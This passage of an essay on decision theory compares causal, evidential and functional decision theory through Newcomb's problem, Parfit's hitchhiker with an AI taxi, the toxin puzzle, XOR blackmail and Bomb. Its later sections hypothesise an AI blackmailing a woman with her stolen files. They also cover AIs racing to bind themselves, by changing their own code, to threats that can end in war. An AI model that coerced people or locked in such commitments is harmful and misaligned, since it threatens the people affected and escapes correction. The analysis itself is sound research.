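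Lu also compares two goalkeepers who each save 99% of penalties. The first watches the kicker's muscles and face until she shoots. If she has a gadget that randomizes the direction of her kick at the last moment but leaves a small scar, CDT recommends using it against him, because it deprives him of information before he predicts her kick. The second goalkeeper predicts her kick when she steps onto the pitch and then closes his eyes. Lu thinks that using the gadget against him would scar her without helping her score, and that people favour the coin against Death because they confuse Death with the first goalkeeper.

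The comparison shows why timing matters to CDT, but it doesn't remove the difference in results. If the second goalkeeper saves 99% of ordinary penalties with his eyes closed, kickers without the gadget score 1% of the time and kickers with it score half the time. Lu accepts that followers of CDT would do badly in Ahmed's case if it were real, but he blames the situation, as two-boxers do in Newcomb's problem.

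Solomon asks whether the coin would be worth having even if it were free. A person who has deliberated to a tie believes she has a 50% chance of dying if she goes to Aleppo. Death is either there or not, so the chance is actually 1 or 0. The coin makes it one-half, which lowers her risk if Death is in Aleppo and raises it if he isn't. Since she thinks the two cases equally likely, Solomon finds it plausible that she should be indifferent to having the coin. But she holds the 50% estimate only until she knows which city she will pick. She knows in advance that once she has picked, she will expect to die.

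The coin gives no protection if Death punishes its use. Armendt mentions a version by the philosopher Paul Weirich in which Death finds out that a person has randomized and comes for her wherever she is, so she pays the fee for the coin and still dies. Armendt regards such rules as an artificial restriction on what a person can do, but he also warns against solving a problem by adding options to it.

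### Newcomb's problem for people who toss coins

In Newcomb's problem, Nozick's rule for people who randomize is that the opaque box stays empty. If the person takes one box with probability p, she collects the $1,000 only when she takes both, so she averages

(1 − p) × $1,000

Under a rule of Aaronson's, which Neal discusses, the AI puts in the million with the same probability p that she will take one box. Her average is then

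p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000

The table assumes that the AI foresees p perfectly.

| | Always one box | Fair coin | Always both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's rule | $1,000,000 | $500 | $1,000 |
| Aaronson's rule | $1,000,000 | $500,500 | $1,000 |

Under Nozick's rule, tossing a coin is worse than either definite choice. Under Aaronson's rule, it earns more than always taking both boxes, but each extra percentage point of probability she gives to taking one box adds $9,990, so always taking one box is best. EDT therefore recommends that, and so does FDT if the AI's forecast follows her reasoning. CDT treats the contents of the box as fixed and recommends always taking both boxes under either rule, since tossing a fair coin after the forecast earns her $500 less on average. If she can bind herself before the AI gathers its information, CDT would recommend committing to one box rather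 than to a coin toss.

Under Aaronson's rule, if she chooses by flipping a fair coin, the AI's prediction matches her choice only half the time, as in matching pennies. Lowering the AI's accuracy saves her money in matching pennies, because the AI wins whatever she loses. But in Newcomb's problem, someone who takes one box gets the million only if the AI has predicted her correctly, so making herself harder to predict costs her money.

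Randomizing also doesn't help when the AI reads p imperfectly. The predictor in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, described earlier, follows a noisy version of Aaronson's rule. Even at exactly the threshold accuracy, every p earns the same. Randomizing can help only under a different kind of rule, such as a majority vote among three simulations, where a small chance of taking both boxes hardly changes the forecast.

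## An AI that helps only people it predicts will keep their word

In matching pennies, a person wants the AI to predict her choice wrongly, but when she needs its help she may want it to predict correctly, because it may help only if it expects her to do something in return. The standard example is the philosopher Derek Parfit's hitchhiker, described below with an AI as the driver.

A woman is dying in the desert with no money on her when a self-driving taxi stops. It could take her to the city, where she could withdraw $1,000 and pay for the ride, but nobody could make her pay once she was there. The taxi's AI examines her and takes her only if it predicts that she will pay. The rescue is worth $1,000,000 to her. The AI is right with probability R, both about people who would pay and about people who wouldn't.

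### What a policy of paying is worth

If her policy is to pay, the AI rescues her with probability R, and she then hands over $1,000. If her policy is to keep the money, the AI rescues her only by mistake, with probability 1 − R.

E(V | policy of paying) = R × ($1,000,000 − $1,000)

E(V | policy of not paying) = (1 − R) × $1,000,000

The first is larger when R × 1,999,000 > 1,000,000, which gives

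R > 0.50025

| Accuracy R | Policy of paying | Policy of not paying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $499,500 | $500,000 |
| 0.6 | $599,400 | $400,000 |
| 0.75 | $749,250 | $250,000 |
| 0.99 | $989,010 | $10,000 |

The threshold in Newcomb's problem was 0.5005, twice as far above 0.5 as the hitchhiker's threshold. This is because a one-boxer gives up the $1,000 whatever the AI predicted, while the hitchhiker pays only if the AI rescues her.

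In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the driver is a human who is good at detecting lies. They call the case equivalent to Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The payoffs fit this, since at 99% accuracy the corresponding policies there earn $990,010 and $11,000, each exactly $1,000 more than here. Yet many people who would pay the driver would also take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the wording may be responsible, because the box story makes the spare $1,000 vivid, while the driver story makes death vivid. People may also feel that keeping the money betrays somebody who saved their life, though that feeling might be weaker if the driver is a taxi's software.

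### In the city

Once she is in the city, CDT advises her to keep the money, because paying can't cause a rescue that has already happened. EDT gives the same advice because she already knows that the AI rescued her, so she would learn nothing good by paying and would be $1,000 poorer. If she follows either theory and can foresee this while still in the desert, she can't honestly say that she will pay, so an accurate AI will usually leave her there.

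Under FDT she pays, because she treats the AI's forecast as depending on the same reasoning she now carries out in the city. The forecast can depend on her reasoning even if the AI reasons differently. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) distinguishes two agents who use similar decision procedures from a predictor that takes somebody else's procedure as an input, and treats the driver as such a predictor. If the taxi only looks up how often people from her postcode pay, the most natural reading of FDT agrees with the other theories that she should keep the $1,000.

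*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes FDT as a combination of its unusual view of what depends on a choice and "updatelessness", which means evaluating a policy without taking later observations into account. Updatelessness is enough to change EDT's advice to the hitchhiker. If she ignores the fact that she is already in the city, EDT gives the two formulas above, which favour paying at any accuracy above 0.50025.

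### When binding oneself helps

Suppose she can sign a contract that forces her to pay. If the AI takes the contract into account and its predictions are 99% accurate, signing raises her average payoff from $10,000 to $989,010. The contract's value under each theory depends on when she signs it.

| When she can sign | Value under CDT | Value under EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI examines her | $979,010 | $979,010 |
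| After the forecast, before she learns what it was | A loss of $1,000 if the AI takes her | $979,010 |
| In the city | A loss of $1,000 | A loss of $1,000 |

Under CDT, the contract is valuable only while signing it can still affect the forecast. Under EDT, it is valuable until she finds out what the AI decided, because until then signing is good evidence about the forecast. A follower of FDT doesn't need the contract at either time. The table assumes that the AI predicts signers as accurately as everyone else.

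Under CDT, a contract signed after the forecast also comes too late in Newcomb's problem. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) describes an extreme case in which the predictor makes its forecast before the person is born. Even if she can bind herself freely, she can't do so early enough to influence the forecast, so under CDT she still takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a follower of CDT who could change how she makes decisions would stop using CDT for predictions not yet made but keep using it for those already made. They report that some causalists accept this inconsistency as rational. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's opt-out offer, the follower of CDT likewise paid 20 cents to stop herself from making a purchase later.

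Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as if one had precommitted. But a defender of CDT can agree that precommitting is rational and still deny that paying without a precommitment is, because signing a commitment in the desert causes the rescue, while paying in the city causes only the loss of $1,000.

### The toxin puzzle

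The hitchhiker has nobody to enforce a contract, so she can offer only her word. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) asks whether a person can commit herself without outside help. A billionaire offers her $1 million if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will detect whether she intends to drink it. If she does, the money will be in her account hours before she is due to drink, and she may then change her mind.

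The rules exclude every outside incentive. She can't sign a contract that gives her assets to a political party she hates if she doesn't drink, or hire a hitman to kill her in that case. She also can't have a hypnotist implant the intention, or make herself forget the details of the offer.

She would happily be ill for a day to earn a million. But she knows that by tomorrow afternoon the money will either be in her account or not, and drinking will only make her ill. She therefore expects not to drink, so she doesn't intend to. Planning to form the intention tonight and drop it in the morning fails for the same reason. Kavka concludes that people can't always form the intentions that would benefit them, just as they can't always hold the beliefs that would benefit them, because "our intentions are constrained by our reasons for action".

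Kavka's scanner reads a present intention, whereas the taxi's AI predicts an act. Someone who somehow formed a sincere intention at midnight to drink the toxin, then changed her mind at breakfast, would keep the million. An AI that predicted her behaviour would try to foresee the change of mind too. Yudkowsky and Soares's driver, who detects lies, is more like the scanner. A hitchhiker who sincerely but wrongly believed that she would pay could get a ride from that driver, but not from an AI that predicted her behaviour more accurately than she did.

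Kavka assumes a perfect scanner. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, allows for errors and reports current estimates of lie-detection accuracy between 0.70 and 0.80. At an accuracy of 0.75, being someone who will pay is worth almost half a million dollars to the hitchhiker, and it would still benefit her at a much lower accuracy. Wapner's model identifies a best course of action in the toxin puzzle, but he considers that action irrational and the model therefore useless to a rational player.

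### Committing by resolve alone

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, thinks it is rational to drink the toxin. He starts with two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. Each would gain if they harvested both fields together. The farmer whose crop ripens second will help first only if he expects help in return, and he is a good judge of sincerity. The other farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so he will gain nothing by returning the help. If he chooses each act by its consequences from that moment on, he can't sincerely promise to return the help, and both men harvest alone.

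Gauthier concludes that such a farmer deliberates badly. He proposes judging a way of deliberating by its whole effect on a person's life, including the acts it makes possible, such as giving a sincere assurance. On this view, a person should keep a commitment if, when she made it, she expected that making and keeping it would leave her better off than making no commitment. The farmer should therefore return the help, the hitchhiker should pay and the millionaire should drink.

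To persuade doubters, Gauthier imagines that the person offered the million could spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in her mouth and a timer that releases the toxin in the morning. If the billionaire accepted this as proof of intention, the money would be worth an uncomfortable night. Simply making up her mind to drink would get her the same million without the straps. He calls it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin". But this comparison assumes that making up her mind would ensure that she drinks as reliably as the straps would, which Kavka denies.

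Parfit (2001) objects that, on Gauthier's view, it can be rational to act on a disposition that has become disastrous, as long as its past benefits outweigh its future harms. His example is someone whose habit of ignoring threats once saved his life and will now kill him. Parfit grants that the view has some appeal when applied to promises. The hitchhiker loses much less than the person in his example, because keeping her word costs her only $1,000.

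Other critics dispute the step from a rational intention to a rational act. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, rejects both Gauthier's argument and the suggestion that intending to drink amounts to promising oneself to drink. Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, criticizes Gauthier together with Edward McClennen, who defends what he calls resolute choice. A resolute person adopts a plan and carries it out even if another act later looks better. A sophisticated person predicts what she will later prefer and considers only plans she expects to carry out. In the desert, a sophisticated hitchhiker who cares only about the money rules out the plan of riding to the city and paying.

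McClennen accepts in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) that his case depends on whether people can carry out such resolutions. If they can't, the sophisticated hitchhiker had no better plan open to her.

Meacham distinguishes two kinds of binding. A person may have an extra option that takes her straight to the end of a plan, as the straps do, or she may have the willpower to carry out whatever she plans. Willpower doesn't help a strict follower of CDT or EDT. If the theory agrees with every step of her plan, she would have acted that way without willpower, and if it doesn't, she stops following the theory when she carries out the plan. A hitchhiker who pays only through willpower is therefore not following CDT or EDT when she pays.

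Some philosophers excuse both theories because only people who can't commit themselves in advance run into trouble. Meacham answers that this amounts to saying the theories would work in a different situation. He describes an alternative, "cohesive decision theory", under which a person does what she would have committed herself to do if she could, judged by her initial beliefs and values. She needs no willpower and no earlier decision. Under the evidential version, the hitchhiker should pay. Under the causal version, she should presumably pay too if her initial beliefs and values date from before the forecast, but a person should still take both boxes if the predictor made its forecast before she was born.

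Critics ask why she should act on her initial beliefs when she now knows more. Meacham correctly replies that the theory doesn't ignore what she has learned, because the policy specifies what to do given that information. But once she is in the city, the policy still requires her to give up $1,000 for a rescue she has already received. The reply probably won't persuade anyone who already found this unreasonable.

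The question may be easier in practice for many people. Suppose the hitchhiker hates breaking her word so much that she would give more than $1,000 to avoid the feeling. Paying is then better for her in the city under all three theories, and both she and the AI can foresee this in the desert. Kavka and Gauthier leave such feelings out of their examples because they want to know what is rational for someone without them. But a dislike of breaking promises has the same effect as a contract if she has it before the AI examines her.

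### The predicted person as a leader

So far the taxi has followed a fixed rule. Suppose instead that its owner wants to make money, and that the AI helps whenever it expects to gain. If the AI can tell how the hitchhiker will act before it decides, she is like the leader in a Stackelberg game. The leader commits to a policy, and the other player sees it and chooses the best response. The hitchhiker pays or refuses after the AI decides whether to help, but her policy is set before that decision.

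The leader may also commit to choosing among actions with set probabilities. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, show how this can affect trust. In their example, Alice can lend Bob $100,000 for an investment. If Bob cooperates, each makes a $20,000 profit. If he defects, he keeps her $100,000. If she doesn't lend, neither gains anything. When Alice can't predict Bob, he does better by defecting whenever she lends, so she doesn't lend.

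Bob acts through a robot, and Alice may be able to examine it first. Suppose that she can see the probability c with which it will cooperate, but not what it will do this time. In thousands of dollars, lending is then worth on average

Alice: 20c − 100 × (1 − c) = 120c − 100

Bob: 20c + 100 × (1 − c) = 100 − 80c

Alice gains by lending whenever c is above 100/120, or about 83.3%.

| Cooperation rate | Alice's average if she lends | Bob's average if she lends |
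|---|---|---|
| 100% | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 90% | $8,000 | $28,000 |
| 85% | $2,000 | $32,000 |
| 83.3% | $0 | $33,333 |
| 80% | −$4,000 | $36,000 |

If the robot cooperates 80% of the time, she walks out and Bob never gets the $36,000. If she can see the odds for free, he does best with a robot that cooperates about 83% of the time, which leaves her almost nothing. If she could see what the robot was about to do, she would lend only when it was about to cooperate. Bob would then average 20c, so a robot that always cooperated would be best for him.

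The hitchhiker can randomize in the same way. Suppose that the trip costs the taxi's owner $200, and the AI sees the probability p that she will pay and takes her whenever p is above 20%. If she commits to paying with a probability just over 20%, she saves almost $800 on average compared with always paying. If the AI instead takes anyone who is more likely to pay than not, she can save almost $500. But if the AI takes her with probability p, lowering p from 100% to 99% costs her almost $10,000 on average, so she should always pay.

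### Why costly prediction ruins trust

Examining somebody usually takes time and computing power. Suppose that Alice must pay $2,000 to examine the robot. A cooperation rate of 85% would just cover this. But by the time she learns the rate, she has already spent the $2,000, so she will lend at any rate above 83.3%. Bob foresees this and sets the rate there. Alice then earns nothing from the loan and loses the $2,000, so she has no reason to examine the robot. If she won't examine it, Bob does better with a robot that always defects, so she doesn't lend. Both end up with nothing, and the same reasoning applies even if the examination costs one dollar.

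Trust survives much better if the examination reveals what the robot will do. With the same $2,000 cost, there is then a stable outcome, meaning that neither Alice nor Bob can gain by changing only their own behaviour. In 98% of cases Bob sends a robot that will cooperate, and otherwise he sends one that will defect. Alice examines the robot 80% of the time and otherwise lends without looking. She averages $17,600 and he averages $20,000. Bob would therefore be better off without the power to randomize inside the robot, although this power earned him an extra $13,333 when examination was free.

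Kovařík and colleagues prove that when the predicted party sees the other side's move before acting, paying to see the predicted party's odds of choosing each action can't produce a new stable outcome that is better for both sides. This applies to the hitchhiker, who knows she is in the city when she decides whether to pay. If the taxi's owner cares only about profit and must pay even a little to examine her, she may be left in the desert because she is free to choose her odds of paying.

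### How partial trust restores it

Suppose that Alice can also lend more cautiously. She might secretly register her business in a place with higher taxes and safer banks. Each of them then gains $10,000 if the robot cooperates, and the robot can take only $25,000 if it defects. The robot can't tell which way she has lent. The cautious loan is worth 35c − 25 to her, so the full loan is better when

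120c − 100 > 35c − 25

which simplifies to c > 75/85, or about 88.2%. If Bob sets the rate any lower, she switches to the cautious loan and his average drops from about $29,400 to about $11,800. He therefore stops at 88.2%. Alice now makes about $5,900 from the full loan, which is more than the examination costs.

She could make the same $5,900 by lending cautiously without examining the robot, but if she always did that, Bob would send a robot that always defects. In the stable outcome at these payoffs, he sends such a robot 8% of the time and the 88.2% robot the rest of the time. She examines the robot 31% of the time and lends in full or walks out depending on what she finds. Otherwise, she lends cautiously without examining it. She averages about $3,400 and he averages about $17,200, so both do better than if she had walked out. The share of robots that always defect is proportional to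 the cost of examining one, so at a cost of $1,000 it would be 4%.

Secrecy produces this result only if the cautious option is also worse for Bob than the full loan when his robot cooperates. Otherwise, he would have no reason to keep the cooperation rate high. For example, if the taxi's owner secretly insured against unpaid fares, the hitchhiker would get the same ride and have no more reason to pay.

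### From a robot to a person

A robot's code determines its odds of cooperating, and Alice can learn them by reading the code or running a copy. For the same reasoning to apply to a person, the AI must be able to read that person's own odds. If it uses only the repayment rate among similar people, the person can't raise its estimate by resolving to cooperate more often. The AI must also base its response on those odds, and the person must know that it will.

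The AI must be unable to predict the outcome of her chance device, or it will foresee her act instead of only the odds. Some unpredictability can benefit both sides. Kovařík and colleagues describe a game in which Bob must keep his profits behind a password. If Alice could predict his exact choices, she could guess the password and take the money, so he would refuse to deal with her. If she can predict only the odds, a randomly generated password protects him, and they can cooperate.

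The largest difference is that a robot carries out its program, while a person decides again when the time comes. Suppose the hitchhiker plans to roll a die in the city and pay if it shows a five or a six. If she follows CDT or EDT and cares only about the money, she will keep the $1,000 whatever the die shows. An AI that can predict her choices accurately will therefore assign zero probability to her paying, unless something already binds her to obey the die.

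## An AI that threatens only people it predicts will give in

The hitchhiker needs the AI to predict that she will hand over $1,000, whereas a person facing blackmail is better off if the AI predicts that she will refuse. Suppose an AI has obtained a woman's private files and can demand $1,000, threatening to publish them if she refuses. Publication would do her $10,000 of harm. The AI makes the demand only to people it predicts will pay, and its predictions are correct with probability R, both for people who would pay and for people who would refuse. It always carries out the threat against anyone who refuses.

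Once the demand arrives, paying costs her $1,000 and refusing costs her $10,000. She pays under CDT because paying prevents publication, and under EDT because a person who pays can expect her files to stay private. An accurate AI predicts this and threatens followers of both theories.

### When refusing costs less

D is the size of the demand and H is the size of the harm. If her policy is to pay, the AI threatens her with probability R, and she then loses D. If her policy is to refuse, the AI threatens her only by mistake, with probability 1 − R, and she then loses H.

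Average cost of a policy of paying = R × D

Average cost of a policy of refusing = (1 − R) × H

Refusing is cheaper when R × D > (1 − R) × H, which gives

R > H / (H + D)

Here the threshold is 10,000 / 11,000, or about 0.91.

| Accuracy R | Policy of paying | Policy of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500 | $5,000 |
| 0.75 | $750 | $2,500 |
| 0.9 | $900 | $1,000 |
| 0.99 | $990 | $100 |
| 0.999 | $999 | $10 |

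In Newcomb's problem, raising the large sum lowers the accuracy needed to make one-boxing worthwhile, but here raising the harm increases the accuracy needed to make refusing cheaper than paying. If publication would do $100,000 of harm, refusing is cheaper only above an accuracy of 0.99. At $1,000,000 of harm, the threshold is 0.999. A threatener can therefore make paying the cheaper policy just by threatening greater harm.

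If the AI is not equally accurate about both groups, refusing costs less on average when the share of refusers it threatens, divided by the share of payers it threatens, is below D/H, here one tenth. If it threatened 5% of payers and only 1% of refusers, refusing would still cost more on average, $100 compared with $50 for paying.

Under FDT, if the AI's forecast depends on her reasoning, she compares the policies of paying and refusing. She refuses if the AI's accuracy is above 0.91 and pays if it is below.

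The assumption that the AI carries out its threats is strong, because the AI gains nothing by publishing the files after she has refused. If it published only 10% of the time, refusing would cost her $1,000 on average, the same as paying. Even a follower of CDT would then have no reason to pay. The AI therefore has a motive to commit itself to publishing.

### Contracts and coins

At 99% accuracy, a contract that stops her from paying is worth $890 to her if she signs it before the AI examines her. If the AI never learns of the contract, it keeps threatening her as often as it threatens payers, and her average loss rises from $990 to $9,900. In Newcomb's problem, a secret commitment costs only $1,000.

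Randomizing can be worse than always paying or always refusing. Suppose the AI's chance of threatening her rises linearly with her probability of paying, from 1% if she never pays to 99% if she always does. If she decides by tossing a coin, she is threatened half the time and loses an average of $5,500 per threat, so the policy costs her $2,750 on average. Always paying would cost her $990 on average, and always refusing would cost $100.

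If the AI threatens only when it expects to profit, she can plan to pay some of the time without attracting threats. Suppose that publishing the files exposes the AI's owner to legal risks worth $200, and that the AI can predict her probability of paying but not the outcome of her chance device. On average, it gains by threatening her only if that probability is above one in six, so she can plan to pay slightly less often than that. If the AI threatens her by mistake anyway, she loses about $8,500 on average instead of $10,000. Like the hitchhiker with her die, she has to follow the device's result if she is threatened, but under CDT or EDT she would pay whatever it showed.

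### XOR Blackmail

Paying at least prevents the harm in an ordinary threat. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares describe a case where paying prevents nothing and EDT recommends it anyway. A woman has heard a rumour that termites have infested her house, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true. It also predicts what she would do if it sent her a letter asking for $1,000. The letter explains the rule, which is that the predictor sends it if exactly one of the following is true:

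- The rumour is false, and she will pay on receiving the letter.
- The rumour is true, and she will not pay on receiving the letter.

(XOR is the logician's name for "one or the other but not both".) If the prediction is always right, there are four possible cases.

| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay | No letter; she loses $1,000,000 | Letter; she loses $1,000 |
| She would refuse | Letter; she loses $1,000,000 | No letter; she loses nothing |

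Once the letter arrives, the house has no termites and she loses $1,000 given that she pays, whereas it has termites and she loses $1,000,000 given that she refuses, so she pays under EDT. The tickle defence doesn't help her, because the rule still connects the termites to whether she pays after receiving the letter, however well she knows her own inclinations.

Under CDT she refuses, because the termites are either in the house or not, and sending money to a blackmailer won't remove them. She also refuses under FDT. The output of her reasoning helps determine whether she gets a letter, but it has no bearing on whether she has termites. If t is the probability of termites, her average losses are

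Policy of paying: t × $1,000,000 + (1 − t) × $1,000

Policy of refusing: t × $1,000,000

Levinstein and Soares count the $1,000 as a loss for a payer even when she has termites, but in that case the predictor wouldn't send her a letter, so she wouldn't pay. Correcting this doesn't change the verdict.

If 1% of houses have termites, a thousand owners who would pay receive 990 letters and pay $990,000 in total, while a thousand who would refuse receive ten letters and pay nothing. Each group has ten infested houses. Among owners who received a letter, the payers lost $1,000 each and the refusers $1,000,000 each. This difference arises because the predictor wrote to payers with sound houses and refusers with infested ones, though a defender of EDT could cite it as evidence that paying makes people richer.

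Before a letter can arrive, a follower of EDT agrees that refusing is the better policy, since resolving to refuse is not yet evidence of termites. She would pay up to $990 for a contract that forbids her to give in. Once she has the letter, she would turn the contract down, because signing it would now be evidence that her house has termites. A follower of CDT doesn't need the contract at either time, although she needed one against the ordinary threat.

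### Refusing a threat that has already arrived

Suppose a follower of FDT always refuses to pay, and the AI with the private files threatens her by mistake. She refuses and loses $10,000 instead of $1,000. Schwarz objects to this kind of choice with an example in which a single payment of $1 would keep a ruinous secret from getting out. The person is certain that she will never face a similar situation again, so refusing won't discourage future blackmailers. Schwarz thinks she obviously should pay, because even if refusers seldom receive such threats, she has already received one and can no longer avoid being blackmailed.

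FDT doesn't always recommend refusing in Schwarz's example. If ruin is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000, FDT recommends refusing a demand for $1 only when the blackmailer's accuracy is above 99.9999%. Against a blackmailer who is right 99.99% of the time, refusing costs $100 on average and paying costs less than $1, so FDT recommends paying. Schwarz says only that the blackmailer is extremely reliable, and his objection applies in full if the blackmailer is reliable enough.

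In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill describes a case called Bomb. A person must take one of two open boxes. The left one holds a live bomb, which will burn her to death if she takes it. The right one is empty and costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated her and put the bomb in the left box only because it predicted that she would take the right one. It left a note explaining this. Its error rate is one in a trillion trillion. She is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her choices again.

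The $100 corresponds to the blackmailer's demand and the bomb to the harm. Under FDT she takes the left box, unless she values her life at more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. FDT violates what MacAskill calls Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that someone who is certain what each option will bring should choose the best one. He thinks any plausible theory should respect this principle.

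Abram Demski, who had commented on MacAskill's draft, replied that people disposed to take the left-hand box almost never see a bomb there. He judges a policy by the probabilities given in the problem, before anyone sees what is in the boxes. On this view, a person who objects to the policy because she can see the bomb is like a gambler who takes an excellent bet, loses and then complains that the bet was irrational. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the gambler can't take back her bet after losing, while the person who sees the bomb can still take the right-hand box.

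Another reply on the same page points out that MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulated person saw. If she saw an empty left box, the forecast depends only on what the person does when the left box is empty. FDT then allows the real person to take the right box if she sees a bomb. The objection works only if the simulated person also saw a bomb, and then the real person may be unable to tell whether she is real or simulated.

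Readers of Schwarz's post defended refusing blackmail in a similar way. They argued that a person who seems to face a threat may exist only in the blackmailer's prediction, and that her refusal there may prevent the blackmailer from threatening a real person. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical.

If the AI's model of the person it threatens is conscious and cares about the original, as in Neal's argument, CDT accepts either paying or refusing as a policy against the $1,000 demand. A person who knows that she would pay thinks she is about equally likely to be the copy or the original. Refusing would save the original $1,000 if she is the copy but lose her an extra $9,000 if she is the original, so she pays. An accurate AI seldom threatens real people who would refuse, so a person who knows that she would refuse can infer from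 the threat that she is almost certainly the copy. She therefore refuses.

Among people who have received a threat, those who pay lose less. Schwarz grants that an engineer should also count the threats an agent avoids, but he thinks a better test of a theory is how well it does across many decision problems, regardless of how they came about. This test is almost certain to favour paying, because it starts after the threat has arrived, and the only benefit of refusing is avoiding threats.

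His own way of resisting blackmail is to change what a person wants. If she is so proud that giving in would feel worse to her than losing another $9,000, all three theories tell her to refuse, and an AI that knows this has no reason to threaten her. Her pride protects her in the same way that a dislike of breaking promises protected the hitchhiker. If the AI threatens her by mistake, the threat is just as harmful, but she can refuse without acting against her own preferences.

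### Which predictors a refusal can influence

Refusing helps only if the AI's forecast depends on how she decides, which brings back MacAskill's objection that there is no fact about which algorithm a physical process implements. He imagines two calculators that are identical except that the second, from a foreign country, shows a minus sign exactly when the first does not. They compute different things if the minus sign means the same in both countries, but the same thing in different notation if people in the foreign country use it to mark positive numbers, and nothing inside the machines determines which description is correct.

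Demski replied that anyone who thinks consciousness depends on computation already needs facts about which computations a brain carries out. This means that another view shares the problem, but it doesn't solve it. The notation at least matters less with a blackmailer, because the AI has to interpret its model's output to decide whom to threaten. If the AI makes no threat whenever the model outputs a particular symbol, that symbol means refusal.

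It is harder to say how closely the model has to resemble her. Levinstein and Soares say a decent but imperfect copy should still count, but concede that no full theory explains when two procedures are similar enough. MacAskill complained that FDT's advice switches suddenly. Demski thinks this is not peculiar to FDT, since any theory that compares expected values switches its advice when one value barely overtakes another. He is right about sudden switches in general, but a follower of CDT can usually work out which side of the threshold she is on.

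If FDT treats too many things as the agent's own procedure, it gives strange advice even when nobody is predicting her. In one of Schwarz's examples, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably never have been born, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore recommends that he have children. A reader objected that the example stops making sense once one asks why the father, and his father before him, had children. Schwarz replied that none of his examples assumes a perfect link between one person's choice and another's.

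FDT's advice also depends on the method of prediction. If a blackmailer threatened everybody with blue eyes because most of them pay, a follower of FDT would pay the $1,000. Levinstein and Soares likewise say that FDT tells her to take both boxes when a Newcomb predictor relies on eye colour, even though 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes. But elsewhere in the paper they say that a reliable prediction depends on her decision procedure however the predictor makes it, even by looking her up in an appointment book. The eye-colour case shows that a prediction can be reliable without depending on her decision procedure.

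A person who receives a threat rarely knows how the AI chose her. Suppose it either models her reasoning with 99% accuracy or threatens everyone in her category. Compared with a policy of giving in, a policy of refusing saves her $890 on average in the first case and costs her $9,000 more in the second. Refusing is therefore the better policy only if she thought, before receiving the threat, that the AI was at least 91% likely to be modelling her.

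### When both sides commit

The AI can also choose a policy. Before it learns whether she will refuse, it can commit to carrying out its threats, just as she can commit to refusing before it threatens her. If publishing costs the AI $200, the results are as follows.

| | AI bound to threaten her and publish | AI not bound |
|---|---|---|
| She is bound to refuse | She loses $10,000, the AI $200 | Nobody loses anything |
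| She is not bound | She pays the AI $1,000 | Nobody loses anything |

This resembles the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. If both throw out their wheels at once, they crash.

Kokotajlo (2019) generalizes the problem in *The Commitment Races problem*. He considers agents who choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls them bullies, because they threaten anyone they expect to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats. Each therefore wants to commit before the other does. An agent comes second if it knows about the other's commitment when it makes its own, even if it commits earlier in time.

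Being able to predict people can be a disadvantage to the AI, because it gains nothing by threatening someone it predicts will refuse. It might do better by committing to threaten everyone without predicting their choices first. Suppose it does this with probability x and otherwise predicts each person's choice perfectly. A policy of refusing then costs a person x × $10,000 on average, while a policy of paying costs $1,000, so refusing is cheaper only if x is below 10%.

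FDT doesn't clearly settle what she should do if the AI may have committed to its threat without predicting her choice. If its commitment has nothing to do with her reasoning, she should pay. But if it committed because it expected people like her to reason this way, her reasoning did influence it, and she may do better to refuse. The AI faces the same question about her refusal, which may or may not depend on how she expected AIs like it to reason.

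Both sides may also commit without knowing that the other has. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), DiGiovanni imagines two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may have made the demand before either finds out. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AIs bind themselves to punish bullies but use different mathematical definitions of a fair division. When they meet years later, each regards the other's reasonable demand as bullying, and they go to war.

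Kokotajlo argues that intelligent agents would all benefit from thinking longer before making such commitments, but each has a reason to commit early, while it still knows too little to do so wisely. He says he holds these claims weakly and isn't certain that the problem is big. He thinks it could be worse for AIs than for people, because an AI can bind itself by changing its code. People can rarely bind themselves so firmly, which can protect them. When Kokotajlo first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to follow it from then on, and he was later glad that he hadn't been able to bind himself.

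The essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) proposed that each side avoid simulating the other until it has made its own commitment. Its author soon found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and now defends a weaker claim, that the proposal could keep a small overlap between two demands from escalating into disaster.

DiGiovanni instead looks for ways to make conflict less destructive without changing what anyone demands. For example, two AIs could agree to accept the result of a simulated war if their bargaining fails. An AI could also give its successor a "surrogate goal", a new goal that the successor cares about slightly more than the original one. Threateners would then target the surrogate, so carrying out a threat would do less damage to the original goal. These remedies work only if the parties haven't already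 made commitments that rule them out.

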